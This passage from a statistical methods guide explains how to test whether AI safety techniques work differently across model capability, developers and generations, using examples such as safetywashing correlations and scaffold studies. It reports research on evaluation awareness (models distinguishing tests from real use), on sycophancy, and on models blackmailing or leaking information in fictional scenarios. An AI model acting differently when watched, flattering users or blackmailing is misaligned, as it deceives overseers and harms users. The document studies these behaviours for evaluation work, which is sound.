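Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but high-scoring models tend to share other traits too. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a published measure based on the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They warn that the index rises together with release date, human-feedback training, architecture and each developer's approach to alignment. A correlation across developers therefore can't show whether capability or one of these other factors is responsible.

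Published indices can also lack scores for weaker models. Merrill and colleagues tried to add three weaker models, but one was missing from the index, so they had to estimate its score. The other two returned too few forecasts in the required format to be usable.

A researcher can also build a simple composite. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, averaged standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran both exams themselves, using the same procedure for every model. But both exams test knowledge, so two models with equal scores may differ in how well they plan or use tools.

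### The "safetywashing" analysis of 2024

The best-known use of a principal component in AI safety is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title refers to passing off ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Ren and colleagues wanted to know how far safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on m capability benchmarks, and standardise each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
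2. Calculate the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which gives an m × m matrix C.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue λ of C and its eigenvector v, so that Cv = λv. The entries of v are the benchmarks' weights.
4. Multiply each model's standardised scores by these weights and add them up. The sum is the model's capability score.
5. Correlate the capability scores with the models' results on a safety benchmark.

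Benchmarks that correlate more strongly with the others get larger weights. If benchmarks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8 and each has a correlation of 0.4 with benchmark 3, then λ is about 2.09, and benchmark 3 gets 73% as much weight as each of the others. The component explains λ/m of the variation, which here is 2.09/3, or 70%.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 base models and 22 chat or Instruct models on 14 capability benchmarks. The component explained 72% of the variation among the base models and 71% among the chat models. Its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96 in both groups, so the two measures were nearly interchangeable for these models, though this is less likely to be true of current models.

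In the next table, a positive correlation means that more capable models scored as safer.

| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.83 |
| ETHICS (moral judgements) | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding power-seeking in text games) | 0.46 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.73 |
| WMDP (lacking hazardous knowledge) | −0.86 to −0.87 |

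The WMDP result is nearly true by definition, because the test counts knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security as unsafe, and more capable models have more of it. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanied the paper, reports a high correlation for around half of the benchmarks.

A reader of the post objected that these correlations might reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks. More capable models came out later, when developers had more safety research to draw on, so they may score as safer because of extra safety training. If future developers remove hazardous knowledge from their models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training.

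One of the authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the choice of models and benchmarks. He defended them as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models improve. He also thought the method makes most sense for models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family.

The paper's results support the objection. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation with capability was −0.25 among base models and +0.55 among chat models. On one set of harmful requests, the correlations were −0.42 and +0.24. A correlation that mixes models with different amounts of safety training is hard to interpret if the kind of training can change its sign. These correlations also don't measure the effect of any safety technique, because no model appears both with and without one.

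### What each kind of group holds fixed

| Group | What it holds roughly fixed | What it leaves mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Developer, release generation, most of the recipe | Anything the developer changes with size, such as length of training |
| Developer | General approach to safety training | Changes between generations |
| Release generation | The methods available at the time | Developer and size |
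| Capability range | General performance | Developer, generation and family |

A model family gives the cleanest comparison of sizes, but many families have only two or three sizes. Groups by developer contain more models, but they mix old and new training recipes. Capability ranges match the question a safety study is meant to answer, but they can turn into groups by developer without anyone noticing. If two developers made all the models in the strongest range, a technique that fails there may be failing because of how those two train their models.

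The best protection is to include several developers in every capability range and several capability levels from every developer. Few studies manage this completely, and the rest should at least show which developers' models are in each range.

### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Evaluation awareness can distort a technique's measured effect, so it matters whether awareness grows with model size. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and the answer can depend heavily on which model families they study.

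Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. Their abstract gives 15 models from 0.27B to 70B parameters in four families: Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS. They measured awareness from the models' activations rather than by asking the models whether they were in a test. At each layer, they took the average difference between a model's activations on prompts that signal a test and on prompts that resemble normal use. They then used this difference as a probe and checked how well it separated 400 other prompts into the same two kinds.

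They measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a random prompt of one kind gets a higher probe score than a random prompt of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For each model they reported the distance from 0.5 at the best layer. An AUROC of 0.3 therefore counts the same as 0.7, which is reasonable because a probe that is reliably wrong also separates the prompts.

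The evidence within families is limited. Gemma 3 has five sizes, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 have two each, and GPT-OSS has one, so only Gemma 3 could show the shape of a trend. These add up to ten models, but the total of 15 may include some of the Qwen 2.5 models that Chaudhary and colleagues tested and then left out of the main analysis.

The researchers give two reasons for leaving Qwen out: its awareness was strongest in unusual layers, and others had reported that Qwen models saw benchmark questions in training. But their appendix shows that awareness did not rise with size in Qwen. Removing a family that breaks the trend makes the trend look more general than it is, even if there were other reasons to remove it.

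Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models with the same two sets of prompts and a very similar probe. The outcome was the highest AUROC at any layer:

| Family | Sizes | Highest AUROC, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.711, 0.791, 0.792, 0.690, 0.754, 0.730 |
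| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.756, 0.660, 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.873, 0.694 |

With 200 prompts of each kind, a score around 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could easily be due to chance. The fall from 3B to 7B and the decline in Gemma 2 are too large to be due to chance.

Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, none of the 11 models completed it accurately, and all of them predicted the test prompts less well than similar ones. Earlier reports of memorisation by Qwen concerned mathematics questions. Qwen may still have learned from general discussion of AI testing, but simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its results.

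These findings are a serious problem for a universal law. They don't show that Chaudhary and colleagues were wrong about their own models, because Manek did not reanalyse their data. The two papers also used different versions of Gemma (2 and 3) and Llama (3.1 and 3.2). Qwen 2.5 is the only family in both papers, and both found that its awareness does not rise steadily with size. It is also the only family that Manek covered more densely than Chaudhary and colleagues did, since Gemma 2 has three sizes and Gemma 3 has five.

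The metrics differ as well. Manek recorded the highest AUROC of any layer, while Chaudhary and colleagues recorded the largest distance from 0.5, which can come from a layer with an AUROC below 0.5. If one layer of Gemma 2 27B had an AUROC of 0.2, Chaudhary and colleagues would have recorded a distance of 0.3, but Manek would still have recorded 0.586. The choice of metric probably doesn't explain the whole decline, though. When Manek asked the Gemma models whether each prompt came from a test, their accuracy also fell with size, from 77.0% to 61.0% to 50.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

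The two papers disagree mainly because they tested different models, and perhaps also because they measured awareness differently. In Manek's data, the rank correlation between size and AUROC across all 11 models is about −0.5, so this is not a case of a rising pooled trend hiding falling trends within families.

To settle the question, someone would have to run one probe on every size of all these families, including Qwen, and report both metrics. They would also have to choose the prompt format by a fixed rule, since GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat format than with two alternatives. Both papers also picked each model's best layer using the same prompts they used for scoring. Larger models usually have more layers, so picking the best one this way gives them a few more chances to score high by luck.

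Until then, a researcher can't use model size as a stand-in for evaluation awareness, and has to measure awareness separately in each model.

### Different trends for different developers

Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks shows how the choice of developers can affect a pooled correlation. One outcome was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between capability and this outcome was −0.45, so more capable models tended to behave worse. They then added 19 models. The correlation was +0.07 among the added models and −0.16 across all 40.

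The change in the correlation from −0.45 to −0.16 is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78 and so includes zero. A different mix of developers doesn't fully explain the change, since subsets of the larger set that matched the original mix still gave a typical correlation of −0.17.

Within developers, the correlations differ in sign:

| Developer | Avoiding blackmail and leaking | Resisting jailbreaks | Number of models |
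|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −1.00 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Qwen | −0.90 | +0.80 | 5 |
| Google | −0.60 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| OpenAI | +0.59 | +0.64 | 8 |
| Anthropic | +0.71 | +0.67 | 5 |

None of these figures is reliable by itself, because four models in random order have a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve. Still, the pooled value of −0.16 describes none of the developers in the table well. The trend can also depend on the behaviour. Qwen's more capable models were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaking but better at resisting jailbreaks.

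Models with similar exam scores behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Developers' training choices are an obvious explanation, but these models may also differ in abilities that the exams don't test.

The audit also shows how unreliable correlations from small groups of models can be. Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to rank models in opposite orders when there were seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A strong trend among seven models in one capability range or family could therefore easily be due to chance.

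Separating developers can also make a trend clearer. Merrill and colleagues studied forecasting accuracy, which is not a safety behaviour, but safety researchers could use the same kind of analysis. They had 28 language models predict quantities in a simulated strategy game, such as a country's treasury many turns later. More capable models made better short-term forecasts but worse long-term ones, mainly because they predicted continued growth in cases where growth later stopped.

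For the four quantities most likely to collapse, the correlation between capability and long-term accuracy was −0.51, or −0.76 after adjusting for developer. Adjustment can strengthen the correlation if developers' models differ in accuracy for reasons unrelated to capability, which adds noise to the pooled trend. It can also do so if developers with stronger models forecast better overall, which partly offsets the decline within each developer when results are pooled.

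Merrill and colleagues then ran several checks that a safety study could copy:

- Within OpenAI alone, the correlation across ten models was −0.80 (p = 0.008). Within Anthropic it was −0.82, but with five models the result was not significant (p = 0.13).
- They left out each of the seven developers in turn. For all six quantities together, the correlation had been −0.42, and it stayed between −0.35 and −0.53.
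- Some of the 28 models were close variants of each other, so they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release lines. The correlation strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68. With the least capable model from each line, it was −0.55.

They also compared Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B, each with and without post-training, on artificial epidemics that grow rapidly and then decline. Size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either did alone. Post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the series at 70B and on 63% at 405B. An index that rises with both size and post-training could not have separated these effects.

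### Different trends for different generations

A developer's approach can change from one release to the next, as Keough (2026) found in *The Granularity Gap*, an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. Keough gave 350 prompts to eight versions from three generations. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. The larger model, Pro, can be compared with the smaller Flash in two generations:

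| Generation | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 1.46 | 1.53 |

Pro was more sycophantic in the first of these generations and slightly less in the second, and this difference between generations is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Averaging the two with equal weight would make Pro look about 0.08 points more sycophantic, which is true of neither generation. A researcher with only the Gemini 2.5 models would have reported that sycophancy increases with size.

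Two features of the study make the comparison less certain. First, the scores average answers given with no added instruction and answers given with one of two instructions against sycophancy, which are themselves safety techniques. The scores therefore mix how sycophantic each model is without an instruction with how it responds to these techniques, and the responses differed. Flash 3.0 did best with the longer instruction, while all the other models did best with the shorter one. Second, the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested, and it got the lowest score. A second judge from DeepSeek gave lower scores overall, and its scores showed no sign that the Gemini judge favoured its own generation, but a gap as small as 0.07 points on a five-point scale still deserves little weight.

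The differences between generations were larger. Without any added instruction, the average rose from 1.90 in Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in Gemini 3.0. Researchers who compared an old small model with a new large one could easily mistake such a change for an effect of size.

Two generations of Alibaba's Qwen differ even more in *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026). The similarity between a model's internal representations of reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts was 0.025 for Qwen 2.5 at 1.5B and 0.830 for Qwen 3 at 1.7B. Amin credits better training data but acknowledges that other parts of the recipe changed too. Either way, a single "Qwen, under 2B" group would hide the difference.

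### How an adjustment can create a trend

Adjusting for a confounder can introduce its own error, especially when the analyst divides by the confounder. Amin's main result concerns HellaSwag, which tests commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. Across eight Pythia models from 70M to 12B parameters, the correlation between the two scores was −0.989, so the larger models reasoned better and were less truthful.

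Amin then divided both scores by the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The correlation became +0.963. The same thing happened in four other families, including BLOOM, where it went from −0.981 to +0.995. Amin concludes that reasoning and truthfulness conflict only in models too narrow to express both.

The division alone could produce this result. In the invented example below, width doubles at each step. One score rises by 10 points per step and the other falls by 5, so their correlation is exactly −1.

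| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 35 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 60 | 30 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

After the division, the correlation is +0.98. Both columns fall because the width grows much faster than either score changes. The new correlation reflects the shared denominator and provides almost no information about reasoning or truthfulness.

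Amin admits that a shared, growing denominator can cause a spurious positive correlation, and defends the conclusion with a separate experiment. In the 1B Pythia model, the similarity between the two kinds of representation fell from 0.725 inside the model to 0.639 at its output. A wider output stage raised it to 0.805. This is evidence that width matters at that model's output, but it doesn't make the +0.963 correlation good evidence for the explanation, because that correlation would probably have appeared whether or not the explanation was true.

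A better test would compare models that have different widths but similar parameter counts and training, and would leave the scores as they are. Adjusting scores can also mislead in tests of safety techniques. If a researcher divides both the bad-behaviour rate and the technique's effect by a capability score that grows quickly, the two results will tend to shrink together, and the effect may seem to depend on the starting rate when it doesn't.

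Adjusting for developer has a different weakness. If each developer contributes only models of similar capability, the adjustment also removes most of the differences in capability. A weak trend may then only mean that too little variation in capability was left to detect one.

### Fixing the groups before seeing the results

Researchers who choose groups after seeing the results can mistake noise for a dependence on capability. Suppose a technique does nothing, and each of six models is equally likely to show a small benefit or a small harm. The results, sorted by model capability, can form 64 possible patterns. If the researchers decided beforehand to compare the three weaker models with the three stronger ones, only one pattern shows a benefit in every weaker model and a harm in every stronger one, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

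If the researcher looks at the results and then puts the boundary wherever it fits best, five patterns qualify, and the chance rises to 5 in 64, or 7.8%. It doubles to 15.6% if the researcher would also have reported the opposite pattern, with harm in the weak models and benefit in the strong ones. It rises further if the researcher can also choose among several capability measures or leave out a model family.

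Merrill and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting their forecasting questions before they examined any correlation with capability. They classified four of the six quantities as liable to collapse, based on how the simulated games developed. More capable models made worse long-term forecasts of all four and better forecasts of the other two. If the signs of the correlations were random, this exact split would have a probability of 1 in 64.

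Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage of data collection but planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. Nobody outside the project timestamped those rules, so they call all their analyses exploratory. Other researchers can avoid this by registering their plans publicly.

For a study of a safety technique, the plan should fix these points before anyone runs the models with the technique:

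1. Name one main capability measure, and score every model on it under the same conditions.
2. Set the boundaries between capability ranges for a reason unrelated to the results, such as equal steps on a published index or the level of the model that the developer intends to deploy.
3. List each model's family, developer and release date, and check that no capability range depends on a single developer.
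4. State what would justify leaving out a model, such as too many unusable answers, and report the results for excluded models separately.
5. Choose at least one family with several sizes, and compare the effect across those sizes as a check on the main analysis.

If the effect changes with the capability score but not with size within any model family, differences between developers or generations are a likely explanation. The next step would be to test models of similar capability from different developers. If the effect changes in the same way with the capability score and with size within families, the case that it depends on capability is much stronger, although a developer that trains its larger models differently could still produce the same pattern.

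## Estimating the effect at each level of capability

After choosing the models and fixing the groups, the analyst measures the effect in each model, plots it against capability and tests whether the effects differ by more than chance. The analyst then fits a statistical model in which the effect can change with capability, and reports the effect at each level, followed by an average if one is needed.

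### Measure and plot each model's effect

Suppose five models score from 1 to 5 on a capability index. Each misbehaves on 40% of prompts without the technique, so differences in their starting rates of misbehavior can't explain differences in the effect.

| Capability | Rate with the technique | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −15 | −18.9 to −11.1 |
| 2 | 29% | −11 | −14.9 to −7.1 |
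| 3 | 35% | −5 | −8.9 to −1.1 |
| 4 | 41% | +1 | −2.9 to +4.9 |
| 5 | 46% | +6 | +2.1 to +9.9 |

Each effect has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 2 points, which takes about 1,000 prompts in each condition. The 95% interval is the effect plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Both runs use the same prompts, so the analyst should subtract the two results prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error from those differences. The difficulty of each prompt then cancels out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes the software package evalstats, recommends reporting intervals on differences of this kind. The package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, but a study of capability needs far more than 15, because with that many prompts the standard errors here would be about 16 points.

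A plot of these effects against capability, with their intervals and a line at zero, already shows the main result. The effects rise steadily and cross zero between capability 3 and 4.

The pooled effect does not show this. The average is −4.8 points with a standard error of 0.9, so z (the estimate divided by its standard error) is −5.4, which is beyond the ±1.96 threshold for significance.

### Test whether the effects differ

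The standard test is Cochran's Q, which compares the spread of the effects with the spread that chance alone would produce:

Q = sum of (effect − average effect)² / (standard error)²

If the technique had the same true effect on every model, Q would be close to the number of models minus one, which is 4 here. It is actually 73.2, and the probability of such a high value by chance is about 5 in 10¹⁵. (If the standard errors differ, the average must weight each effect by 1 divided by its squared standard error.)

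It is safer to estimate the difference between two effects directly, with its own interval, than to check whether the effects' intervals overlap. In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) infer a difference between two models when their intervals don't overlap, and equivalence when one interval lies inside the other. But the intervals at capability 3 and 4 overlap, even though the difference between the two effects is 6 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 11.5 that excludes zero. The rule for equivalence is riskier, because a very noisy estimate has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other.

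Q also treats the five estimates as independent, although all the models answered the same prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses an analysis of variance that first removes the differences between questions. On real exam results from six models, this raised the test statistic from 2.90 to 4.45. The method compares models' scores, but an analyst can apply it to the change in each prompt's result to test whether the technique's effect differs between models.

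### Fit a trend with capability

Q doesn't show whether the differences have anything to do with capability. For that, the analyst can fit a line through the effects, a method called meta-regression:

effect = −4.8 + 5.4 × (capability − 3)

The effect rises by 5.4 points per unit of capability (interval 4.2 to 6.6) and crosses zero at a capability of 3.9 (interval 3.5 to 4.3). The line accounts for 72.9 of the 73.2 in Q, leaving 0.3 unexplained. Chance alone would leave about 3, so these invented results fit the line more closely than real ones probably would.

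A straight line can hide a sudden change. If the effects were −12 in the first four models and +6 in the fifth, the line would give −1.2 for the fifth, a slight benefit, even though that model's own result shows harm. The unexplained part of Q would be 32.4, which clearly indicates that the line doesn't fit. The report should therefore show each model's own result next to the line.

Errors in the capability score also flatten the estimated slope. If a fifth of the variation in the scores is error, the slope will be about a fifth too small on average. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) criticises some methods of extracting capability scores for ignoring such error, and others for producing scores that mostly track model size.

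### Test for a sign reversal

A slope is compatible with a technique that helps every model, only less and less. The Gail-Simon test checks for an actual reversal:

1. Divide each effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the results for the models that the technique helped (92.75 here) and for those it harmed (9.25).
3. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value, which for five groups is 6.50 at the 5% level.

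Since 9.25 exceeds 6.50 (p = 0.014), chance is unlikely to explain the change of sign. But 9.0 of the 9.25 comes from the strongest model, so the result is good evidence that the technique harms this model and much weaker evidence that it harms strong models in general.

The test is significant only if both the benefit and the harm are clear, so a small study will often miss a real reversal. A result below the critical value does not rule one out.

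### Five models as a sample of models

The average's standard error of 0.9 accounts for chance variation in the prompts but treats these five models as the only ones of interest. To estimate the average effect on models like these, a developer also has to account for the choice of models. The effects have a standard deviation of 8.6 across the five models, which gives a standard error of 8.6/√5 = 3.8. The average of −4.8 is then no longer significant (z = −1.3), and its confidence interval, adjusted for the small sample, runs from −15.4 to +5.8.

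For a single new model drawn from the same range, the interval is roughly −30 to +21, so someone who knew only the average could say almost nothing about the effect in that model.

### The scaffold study

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) shows all this happening with real models. It studies scaffolds, software that wraps a model and organises its work into several steps. Scaffolds aren't a safety technique, but the same methods apply. The preregistered study ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers.

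The next table gives the share of answers that were *not* sycophantic, so a positive change is an improvement:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

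The pooled change is close to zero, but two of the five models changed by more than 15 points, in opposite directions. A test for interaction across all three scaffolds gives a statistic of 183.9 on 12 degrees of freedom (p < 10⁻³²). A rough calculation from the published rates puts the Gail-Simon statistic for map-reduce at about 32, above the critical value of 6.50.

This shows that the effect depends on the model, but not that it depends on capability, which Gringras did not measure. Each model comes from a different developer. The model with the best starting rate also worsened the most and the one with the worst starting rate improved the most, which may partly reflect how far each rate could fall or rise.

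The study also shows how much an average depends on which models are in it. An earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, reported a pooled improvement in sycophancy of at least 2.1 points for every scaffold. Gringras later removed the results for a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, because an older version of Gemini had answered those questions. The pooled change under map-reduce then fell to 0.4 points, while the changes for Opus and Llama 4 stayed the same.

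Across all four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, with an interval of 6.4 to 8.1. That interval accounts for repeated use of the same prompts but not for the choice of models. The six models' separate changes range from −15.5 to +0.9 points. Treating them as a sample gives an average of about −7.0, with an interval of −14.6 to +0.6. The published interval is therefore right for these six models but much too narrow to predict the change in a seventh.

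Some of the loss also came from how it was measured, because map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from the partial questions. On 200 questions about bias and common misconceptions, restoring the options recovered 40 to 91% of the loss in four models, but none of it in Llama 4.

### A multilevel logistic regression

The calculations so far start from one effect per model. A multilevel logistic regression works from the individual answers and handles prompts, models and families together:

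log-odds of a bad response = β₀ + β₁T + β₂C + β₃(T × C) + prompt + family + model + T × (family′ + model′)

- T is 1 with the technique and 0 without it.
- C is capability, measured here from the middle model (capability minus 3).
- β₁ is the technique's effect at C = 0, and β₃ is the change in that effect per unit of capability. β₃ is the interaction.
- The prompt, family and model terms allow each of these its own starting level.
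- The terms family′ and model′ allow the technique to work better or worse in a given family or model than its capability would predict.

The regression assumes that each of the last five terms follows a bell curve centered on zero, and it estimates the width of each curve. A fuller version also lets the technique's effect vary from prompt to prompt.

In the invented data, β₁ is about −0.22 and β₃ is about 0.24. At capability 5, the technique raises the log-odds by −0.22 + 2 × 0.24 = 0.26, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and raises the rate from 40% to about 46%. Few readers can interpret log-odds, so the report should give the predicted rates with and without the technique and the difference in percentage points.

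The most important terms are family′ and model′. Without them, the regression treats thousands of answers from five models as independent evidence about how models respond, which makes the interval around β₃ far too narrow. If every model comes from a different family, the data cannot separate the two terms, and the analyst has to drop one.

Mandujano Reyes instead gives each model its own fixed value, which suits a leaderboard because a leaderboard compares only the models on it. The same paper shows why the prompt term is necessary. A first analysis accounted for the subject of each question but not for the question itself, and the standard error for a difference between models was 0.0157. Adding a term for each question lowered it to 0.0130.

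Other work also supports using multilevel models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods which ignore the grouping of the data give biased estimates and can produce spurious differences between models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues compare multilevel models with simpler methods. They report that the two approaches give similar estimates of accuracy if the multilevel model is well specified, and that the multilevel model estimates uncertainty more efficiently. It also makes more assumptions, though the analyst can check some of them.

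### When partial pooling hides a reversal

A multilevel model estimates each model's effect partly from that model's own results and partly from everyone else's. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In its simplest form:

partly pooled effect = B × average effect + (1 − B) × model's own effect, where B = s² / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the model's own effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across models. A model's estimate moves closer to the average when its own result is noisier or when the models seem more alike in their true effects.

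In the invented data, s is 2 and τ is about 8.3, so B is only 0.05 and the estimated effect for the strongest model shrinks from +6 to +5.4. With about 60 prompts instead of 1,000, s would be 8, B would be 0.48, and the estimate would shrink from +6 to +0.8.

Partial pooling usually improves the estimates, since extreme results from small samples are often partly luck. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it particularly for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each. But it can hide a real reversal if a study has many weak models and few strong ones. Suppose ten weak models have effects of −12 points (a benefit) and two strong ones have effects of +6 (a harm), all with a standard error of 6. The average is −9 and Q is 15 on 11 degrees of freedom (p = 0.18), so the effects seem fairly similar. B, the weight given to the average, is then 0.73, and the estimate for each strong model changes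 from a harm of 6 points to a benefit of 5.

Including the interaction between technique and capability corrects this. The estimate for a strong model then moves towards the results of other strong models instead of the overall average. In this example it would stay at +6, with an interval of about −2 to +14 for the two strong models together. That interval includes zero, but it fairly represents what the study found.

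Bayesian versions of the regression also need a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. Several examples in *HiBayES* use a prior that makes it 95% likely that the standard deviation between groups is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. In the invented data, the standard deviation of the technique's effect between models is about 0.37 on that scale. Many prompts per model would largely override such a prior, but with few prompts the prior would pull the estimates for the strong models towards the average. The analyst should try a wider prior and report whether the estimate for the strongest models changes.

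### More models, or more prompts?

Extra prompts make each model's effect more precise but reveal nothing about how other models would respond. With τ at 8.3 points, as in the invented data, the standard error of the average effect depends mainly on the number of models:

| Models | Prompts per model in each condition | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 3.7 |
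| 10 | 500 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 250 | 2.1 |

Ten times as many prompts barely help, whereas spreading the same number of prompts over four times as many models nearly halves the error.

The slope has the same problem. The invented effects lie almost exactly on a line. If real effects scattered around that line by another 5 points for reasons specific to each model, the interval around the slope of 5.4 would run from about 0 to 10.8 with five models, even if the trend looked clear on the plot.

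Models from one family often respond alike, so they count for less than their number suggests. The effective number of models is

number of models / [1 + (models per family − 1) × r]

where r is the correlation between the technique's effects within a family. Ten models from two families, with r at 0.5, are worth about 3.3 independent ones. Training runs that share a starting model overlap even more, like the ten runs at 70B in the consistency-training study. A family of several sizes is still valuable for estimating the slope, because anything that shifts the whole family equally cancels out. But one family gives only one slope, and other families may have different ones.

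Prompts can also overlap in meaning. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by similarity of meaning in four tests of resistance to attacks and found that the usual count overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. In the invented data, Q would remain significant even after dividing by 5.6, but the Gail-Simon statistic would fall below 6.50 after dividing by any factor above 1.4. This correction is probably too pessimistic for a study that compares results on the same prompts with and without the technique, since similar difficulty cancels out and only similar responses to the technique remain.

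Repeated attempts at one task also give overlapping information. When Luettgau and colleagues gave models ten attempts at each task in a test of AI agents, the models mostly passed all ten or failed all ten, so ten attempts at a task gave little more information than one.

### Why interactions need more data

If a study has equal numbers of weak and strong models, and the effect in each half has a standard error of s, then the average of the two effects has a standard error of s/√2. The difference between them has a standard error of s × √2, which is twice as large. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes four times as much data as detecting an average effect of that size. If the difference is only half as large as the average effect, detecting the difference takes 16 times as much data as detecting the average.

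A study with an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points has only a 29% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the effect between weak and strong models. For a difference of 2.5 points, the chance is about 11%. Most studies have sample sizes chosen to detect the average effect, so a finding of "no significant interaction with capability" usually provides very little information about the interaction.

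### Guard against chance findings

A study that tests many subgroups will find some apparent effects by chance. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, comparing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of studies, although each test had a 5% error rate. Correcting for the number of tests reduced this to 4%. In the real exam data, five of the 15 differences between models seemed significant before correction and three after.

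Holm's method corrects for testing several effects at once. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the invented data, four of the five effects remain significant, including the harm to the strongest model (p = 0.003).

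Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the effects at once. This is partly right, since partial pooling moves estimates that are extreme by chance back towards the rest. But it doesn't prevent the analyst from choosing the capability measure or the outcome after seeing the results, so the analyst still needs a registered plan, which should name one main test. The slope of the effect with capability is a good choice because it replaces ten pairwise comparisons of five models with a single number.

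In the scaffold study, Gringras registered four predictions about how scaffolds would affect particular benchmarks, and only one came true. Without the registered plan, Gringras could easily have presented the other three results as expected. Registration didn't prevent departures from the plan, since the study added a sixth model and replaced the registered multilevel model with a simpler regression. The paper lists these changes in a table, so readers can judge whether they matter.

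Gringras also ran 18 versions of the main analysis, leaving out different models and benchmarks and treating unreadable answers differently. The harm from map-reduce was significant in all 18, while the much smaller effect of another scaffold was significant in 12. For a study of capability, the most useful check of this kind is to leave out each model in turn, starting with the strongest.

### Report the effect at each level

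For the invented data, a full report would include this table along with each model's family, number of prompts and rates with and without the technique:

| Capability | Model's own effect (95% interval) | Effect from the line (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 (−18.9 to −11.1) | −15.6 (−18.6 to −12.6) |
| 2 | −11 (−14.9 to −7.1) | −10.2 (−12.3 to −8.1) |
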